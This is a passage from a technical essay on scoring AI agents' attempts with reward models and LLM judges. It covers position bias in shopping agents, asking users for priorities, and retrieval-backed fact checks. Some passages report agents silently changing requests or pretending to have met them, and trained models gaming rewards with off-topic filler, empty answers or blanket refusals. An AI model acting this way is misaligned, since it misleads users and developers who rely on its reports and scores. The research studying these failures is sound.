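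The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second measures how much of a reference list of reasons the judge found. A wrong verdict therefore earns nothing, however good the reasons, and a correct guess with bad reasons earns little.

The second factor made a large difference. Before reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter judge reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons 11.5% of the time. Rewarding only the verdict raised this rate to 21.6% and lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark with misleading differences in style, from 73.5% to 71.8%. Training with both factors lowered the rate to 5.1% and raised accuracy to 76.1%. A language model also produced the reference reasons, so the figures partly measure agreement with that model.

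This training fits the toothpaste error well, since the judge learns to look for differences like "with Fluoride" against "fluoride free". The shade is a harder case because the instruction names both the size and the colour, so both differences are material, and the label doesn't rank them. The ranking happens in the final step, where the large model that wrote the examples assessed how serious each failure was. The trained judge imitates those decisions, so whatever it learns about the relative importance of size and colour comes from the larger model.

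### Borrowing a general model's priorities

Chen and colleagues similarly propose letting a prompted language model adjust the trained reward model's scores. A large model has been trained on many reviews from people whose blinds didn't fit, so it may have learned how much fit matters. But experiments with shopping agents give reason to doubt that its choices reflect only sensible priorities.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that shows eight products in two rows of four. They asked models to choose a good product for a typical person, without naming any requirements. Over 500 trials in each of eight product categories, they shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and tags such as "Sponsored". They then estimated each feature's effect with a formula that extends Bradley-Terry from two options to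 eight.

Position had a large effect. For GPT-4.1, the top row added 1.05 to a product's score and the first column 1.12. The top left corner therefore added 2.18 compared with the least favoured position, which made GPT-4.1 almost nine times (e^2.18) as likely to choose an identical product there. The ratio was about eight for Claude Sonnet 4 and three and a half for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models favoured different columns, and after an update Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom. Telling a model to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

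The models also missed small but clear advantages. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 28.7% of the time. Sellers could influence the models' choices. After another AI agent rewrote a product's description once, the product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments.

These results are less damaging for scorers than for shopping agents. A scorer that sees one attempt at a time can't favour an attempt for being in the top left corner of a list. The models in the study all date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest almost never failed when the prompt named a colour, a brand or a budget. The results still show that a model's choices are a poor guide to its priorities, because so much else affects those choices.

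A better way to measure those priorities is to hold the other attributes equal. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) did this with 17 models, asking each to choose between two products open in separate browser tabs. The experiment used the original products first, then pairs with the same rating, and then those same pairs at the same price. A developer could take two shades with equal prices and ratings, one the wrong size and the other the wrong colour, and swap their positions. If the model's choice depends on position rather than size, its judgment isn't worth using.

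Asking for priorities before any products are on the screen is safer still. The developer can ask a language model "Which matters more for a window shade, the right size or the right colour?", with the options in both orders, and the model answers without seeing a layout or a seller's description. The developer can then read the answers, correct them, and use them to label partial matches or set the weights of a checklist. This would probably work for window shades, where most people agree, but it can't work where the right answer differs from buyer to buyer.

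### Asking the user

When the importance of an attribute depends on the buyer, someone has to find out what each buyer wants. Some shopping systems avoid this by ranking conditions in a fixed order. *MACS* (2026), for example, describes a shopping assistant that drops the least critical optional condition when it finds fewer than three products, then drops the next least critical if necessary. It never relaxes a price ceiling or a brand exclusion, and it tells the user which conditions it loosened.

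An agent should tell the user when it can't fully meet a request, because a silent change to the request is easy to miss. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, sorts responses to impossible requests by whether the agent admits the problem, offers an alternative, silently changes the request or pretends to have met it. An agent that uses best-of-N and buys the highest-scoring partial match without telling the user has silently changed the request, even if its scorer weights every attribute correctly.

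An agent can also try to work out the user's priorities from the conversation. In *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) tested this with 122 car searches in which no car met every condition. Each simulated buyer had randomly chosen priorities, which GPT-5 had turned into a short personal description. The agent therefore couldn't tell from general knowledge about cars which condition to drop, and had to learn it from what the buyer said.

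Kurmaz compared three ways for an agent to judge which of a buyer's conditions matter more, using models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. The agent could judge the importance of each condition as the buyer described it, weigh all the conditions together at the end, or compare them two at a time. Weighing them together was the most accurate at choosing which condition to drop, at 56%. Judging them one at a time, with a model trained for the task, best matched the buyers' preferences overall, at 48%. All three did better than methods that ignored the buyer's priorities. Still, random guessing would pick the right condition to drop 25% of the time in searches with four conditions and 50% in those with two, so small models often misread what a buyer would give up, though larger models may do better.

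Asking the user which attribute matters more would avoid much of this guesswork, but most agents that ask questions do so to fill in missing information. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a WebShop agent can request clarification as one of its actions. It rates how likely the user is to have an unstated preference, and it must ask if the rating passes a threshold. *RealWorldShop* (2026) instructs its agent to ask when a budget or size is missing. The buyer of the window shade had stated both a size and a colour, so neither rule would have led to a question. The problem appeared only after the search, when neither of the two attempts met both conditions.

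The agent should therefore ask after it has searched, and only if it has found no full match but has found partial matches that fail in different ways. In the earlier invented example, where an attempt has a 10% chance of a full match and a 30% chance of each kind of partial match, this happens with probability

$$0.9^N - 2 \times 0.6^N + 0.3^N$$

That is 34% of tasks after ten attempts and 4% after thirty, so more searching spares the user most of the questions, provided the store stocks a full match. The scorer still has to recognise which conditions each purchase meets, as a checklist does, but it no longer has to know which condition matters more.

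The question should offer a choice between real products, such as a white shade that is too narrow and a black one that fits. This is easier to answer than "How important is colour to you?", and people's stated priorities often fail to predict their choices, as the survey of chatbot users found. Each answer also gives the developer a labelled pair of partial matches, which ARMAP's training data lacked. With enough answers about a type of product, the scorer could learn when buyers agree, and those questions could be dropped.

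## Giving a scorer the facts it lacks

A user can say whether size or colour matters more, but shouldn't have to supply facts such as how long dragonflies live. The scorer could get those from a larger language model or from documents. If neither settles a point, the scorer could leave it out of the score.

### Combining a language model with a trained scorer

Chen and colleagues proposed correcting their reward model's scores with a prompted language model, but they didn't test the idea or explain how to combine the two.

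Their results do show that a larger model cannot simply replace the trained one. On ScienceWorld, the prompted Llama 70B was worse than the trained reward model at choosing among the Phi agent's attempts, even though Llama has more than twenty times as many parameters and almost certainly knows more about animals.

The prompt may have limited Llama's performance. It specified a score from 0 to 1 and included two worked examples. In one, an agent has to find a non-living thing and move it to a purple box. The agent focuses on a glass cup but fails to move it, and this attempt receives 0.75. A model that imitates such round numbers may often give two attempts the same score, which makes it less useful for best-of-N.

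The simplest combination would add the two models' scores together. But Llama's weaknesses as a scorer would then affect every attempt, including those that require no biology. A narrower combination would use the language model only for the facts:

1. The language model reads the instruction and the list of animals outside, and works out that the task depends on three lifespans.
2. It gives each lifespan in answer to a separate question, since models often rank items better this way than by comparing them directly.
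3. A program sorts the lifespans and rewrites the instruction as "focus on the parrot egg, then on the baby dragonfly."
4. The trained reward model scores every attempt against the new instruction.

Nobody has tested this on ARMAP, but the reward model's training data includes similar instructions, such as "Focus on the jug in the greenhouse." The language model would run once per task instead of once per attempt, and a developer could read the lifespans it supplied. It would not receive the agent's attempts, so mistaken claims in them could not affect its output.

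The language model's own mistakes would still seriously affect the agent's choices, because all the attempts share one instruction. Suppose half of the agent's attempts choose the dragonfly and the reward model follows the instruction perfectly. Best-of-ten then selects the dragonfly almost exactly as often as the language model gets the order right. If the language model consistently gets the order of these animals wrong, the agent almost always picks the chipmunk.

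### Checking answers against documents

Documents can supply facts that no model reliably remembers. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used them to train language models to make fewer factual errors. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers search the web using an existing answer to each question and save up to ten pages. They drop questions with fewer than three pages.
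2. During training, the model writes an answer, and a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
3. A second model, Qwen3 32B, reads the question, the answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer scores 0 if the second model finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

They compared this reward with two others on Qwen3 8B. One was an LLM judge's rating of overall quality, and the other was based on the share of an answer's claims that the documents supported. The table's last column is an average over ten benchmarks of general ability.

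| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| Supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| No contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

Training on the judge's rating made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The judge apparently gave accuracy too little weight, which access to more facts would not fix.

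The contradiction check mostly taught the model to leave out claims it would have gotten wrong. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When the model had to answer every question in a trivia set, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. These results agree with Yue and Vance's finding that little of a grader's knowledge passes to the model it trains.

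An agent could gain more by using the check to choose among its attempts, because it would then use the documents for every choice. The dragonfly example shows some of the difficulties. "Focus on the baby chipmunk" is a command, so the scorer would first have to turn it into a claim, such as "the chipmunk has the shortest life of the three." A page comparing these three animals probably doesn't exist, so the checking model would have to combine several pages. One of them might mention the years dragonflies spend as larvae, which could lead the model to reject the benchmark's correct answer.

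A score of 0 or 1 also produces many ties. The trained reward model could break them by ranking the attempts that pass the check.

Another weakness is that an error passes if the documents don't contradict it, and an answer with little content is unlikely to contradict anything. In one test, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues prevented this by tripling the penalty for drifting from the original model.

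### Letting the scorer search

A scorer can also choose what to look up. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before comparing two long answers. To make the training pairs, they had a language model write a question based on a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They counted the answer written with the document as better.

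The scorer earned a reward for a correct verdict, plus a bonus for choosing a suitable search tool if the verdict was also correct. Without the bonus, it tended to stop searching and guess. When it could earn the bonus even with a wrong verdict, it searched far too much.

On new pairs of the same kind, the trained scorer picked the better answer 91.3% of the time. A similar model trained on the same pairs without search reached 68.0%. The best prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 58.3% without search and 63.2% with it.

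These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of search. A scorer could do well by finding the original document and choosing the answer that resembles it, even if the other answer was just as accurate. The labels may also reflect something besides accuracy, because DeepSeek V3.1 without search agreed with them on only 33% of the medical pairs, whereas a judge that merely lacked the facts should have agreed about half the time.

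On two established benchmarks, the trained scorer averaged 78.5%. RRM, a scorer of the same size that cannot search, averaged 78.1% despite training on about fifteen times as much data.

Findeis and colleagues added search to existing judges without training them. Their system splits an answer into single facts, rewrites each one so it makes sense on its own, and checks it on the web. On their pairs of answers with planted errors, this raised the accuracy of a simply prompted GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%.

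But with a more detailed prompt, which included an instruction to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without search and 80% with it. Most of the gain therefore didn't require new facts. GPT-4o may already have had many of the facts but failed to use them when given the simple prompt.

Running code made a bigger difference. On difficult programming problems, it raised the accuracy of the judge with the detailed prompt from 38% to 72%. On easy ones, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, it lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the tool-using judges' errors and found that in 18 of them, the judge made the same wrong choice without the tool. A developer should therefore try a better prompt before building a search system.

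### What a judge needs to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on the material it receives. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) checked 1,100 claims with and without the source document. Accuracy was the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flagged and the share of supported claims it did not flag, so guessing would score 50%.

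The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but the choice of judge affected scores far less than access to the document did. The document would probably help less with a fact like the lifespan of a common animal, because the claims tested here were about what a particular document supported, which a judge can't reliably tell from general knowledge.

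The wrong source can make a judge worse. In another test, Gemini made an average of 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer when it had no source. The right source reduced this to 7.5, and a source for a different question raised it to 20.9.

A correct reference answer can also mislead a judge. Gemini scored 76.9% when it checked news summaries against the original article. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered this to 61.8%, mainly because Gemini flagged true sentences that weren't in the reference. But a reference helped on questions with only one right answer. A question about lifespan is closer to this kind, provided the instruction makes clear whether larval years count.

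A scorer could work from a few relevant sentences instead of the whole source. Given only the 11% of the text closest to the claims, Gemini found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, though it made slightly more false complaints.

In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied the knowledge they gave to question-answering models. The table shows the accuracy of those models, not of judges.

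| Knowledge supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.6% |
| A random half | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| All of it | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Irrelevant | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| False | 35.8% | 32.8% |

These results matter for the proposed combination because the language model that supplies the lifespans is also answering questions. Retrieved text about the wrong animal could make its answers less accurate than they would be without retrieval.

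A judge's missing knowledge can do further harm when an agent revises its work after reading the judge's comments. Kumar and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answers to questions once, using comments from Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama's accuracy rose by 15.7 percentage points when Haiku had the source material and fell by 7.3 points when it didn't. With Gemini as the judge, accuracy rose by 1.3 points with the source material and fell by 3.7 points without it. Telling Llama to revise without giving it any comments lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points.

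### True statements that earn undeserved points

A document can confirm that a statement is true without showing that it is relevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found this problem when they reproduced five methods for training models to be more accurate. The main part of the reward in one method, FactGRPO, is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the retrieved evidence supports. An answer with six supported claims out of twelve earns 6/13, or 0.46. Adding six true but off-topic claims raises the reward to 12/19, or 0.63, although the answer is no more useful. The researchers call such additions filler. The full reward includes a term for relevance, but it had little influence, and the reward still rose with the amount of filler.

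It is less clear that the model learned to exploit this. Filler appeared in 36% of its biographies, but the rate was 36% to 46% for every method that produced long answers. The training run was also a tenth as long as the original, so the model had less time to learn to do so. Some of the filler may also have been mislabeled. When two of the researchers checked a sample of claims, they agreed with 99% of the automatic "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

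The contradiction check is less vulnerable to filler. An answer without contradictions already gets the maximum score, so filler can't raise it, and each extra claim could introduce a mistake.

Another solution is to list the relevant facts before scoring any answer. In *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a language model search for passages, extract the facts that help answer the question, and label each one "vital" or "okay." A 4-billion-parameter model then checks which of these facts an answer contains, so filler adds nothing to the score.

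Ma and colleagues report that this small model performs about as well as one with more than 200 billion parameters. The division of labour resembles the one proposed for the animals, where a large model finds the facts once and a small one does the repeated scoring. Their system also discards passages from the wrong period. For a question about a phone's camera, for example, it discards pages written before the phone's release. This should help with facts that have changed.

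A reward for supported claims also treats a true claim as false if the search finds no evidence for it. When Amatya and colleagues compared an automatic checker with their own judgements, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The share of supported claims also depends on the documents used. It fell by about twenty percentage points when they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results.

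### Withholding a score when unsure

If neither a model nor a search settles a fact, the scorer can be cautious, but the right kind of caution depends on how the agent uses the score.

With best-of-N, the scorer has to give the dragonfly and the chipmunk equal credit so that the disputed fact doesn't affect the ranking. Lowering every attempt's score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. In an earlier example, an agent chose the dragonfly in 90% of its attempts, but best-of-ten with a scorer that always preferred the chipmunk reduced the dragonfly's share of final choices to 35%. If the scorer ignored the choice of animal, that share would stay at 90%.

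The agent could do even better by taking the most common answer among its ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, it would be right 99.9% of the time. But voting helps only if the agent is usually right. For an agent that is right in only 40% of single attempts, the same rule would lower accuracy to 27%.

In reinforcement learning, giving both animals equal credit avoids reinforcing a mistake. Lowering the score of every unverified answer is riskier, because the agent could learn to avoid a whole category of correct answers, as Yue and Vance's models did with the capitals of former states.

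A developer can also reward the trained model for admitting that it doesn't know. KnowRL, another of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Leaving aside the other parts of its reward, a model that is right with probability p can expect

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

points from answering. This is more than the 1 point for declining only if p is above two thirds. In practice the balance was fragile. The model ended up refusing to answer when Amatya and colleagues used the learning rate from the published code or skipped a preliminary training stage.

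The contradiction check is even more lenient, because it gives "I don't know" the full score of 1. No answer can score higher, so only the penalty for drifting from the original model encourages the model to keep answering.

All these methods work better if the scorer can tell when it is likely to be wrong, which is hard. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from the supplied knowledge whether a model would answer correctly. Their better measure had a correlation of about 0.3 with correctness across all conditions, but at most 0.13 when the model had all the knowledge it needed. The measure could partly detect missing knowledge, but not which answers would be wrong even when no knowledge was missing.

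Agreement between repeated answers is a more promising signal. Yue and Vance found that training on this agreement worked almost as well as training on an answer key, although agreement can't reveal a mistake the model makes consistently. For the animals, a scorer could ask the language model for the lifespans ten times and ignore the disputed choice unless at least nine answers gave the same order.

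### Facts that documents rarely state

Search works best for facts that people look up, such as how long chipmunks live. It is less likely to find facts that seem too obvious to write down. A product page might list a shade as 72 inches wide, but probably won't mention that it can't hang inside a 66-inch window frame. A page about speakers may not mention that the two units in a soundbar should match.

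Both ways of using documents handle such facts badly. If the scorer looks only for contradictions, it will accept a shade that doesn't fit. If it requires support, it will give no credit for correctly observing that the shade is too wide. A large language model is probably a better source, since it can combine the two widths with what it has learned about windows.

Relative importance is even harder to look up. Customers may learn from a buying guide to measure the window first, but they are unlikely to learn from it whether the wrong size is worse than the wrong colour. A scorer that found the guide would still need to weight size and colour correctly.

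Avoiding the toothpaste error required no outside fact, so retrieved documents would only have lengthened the reward model's input. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.
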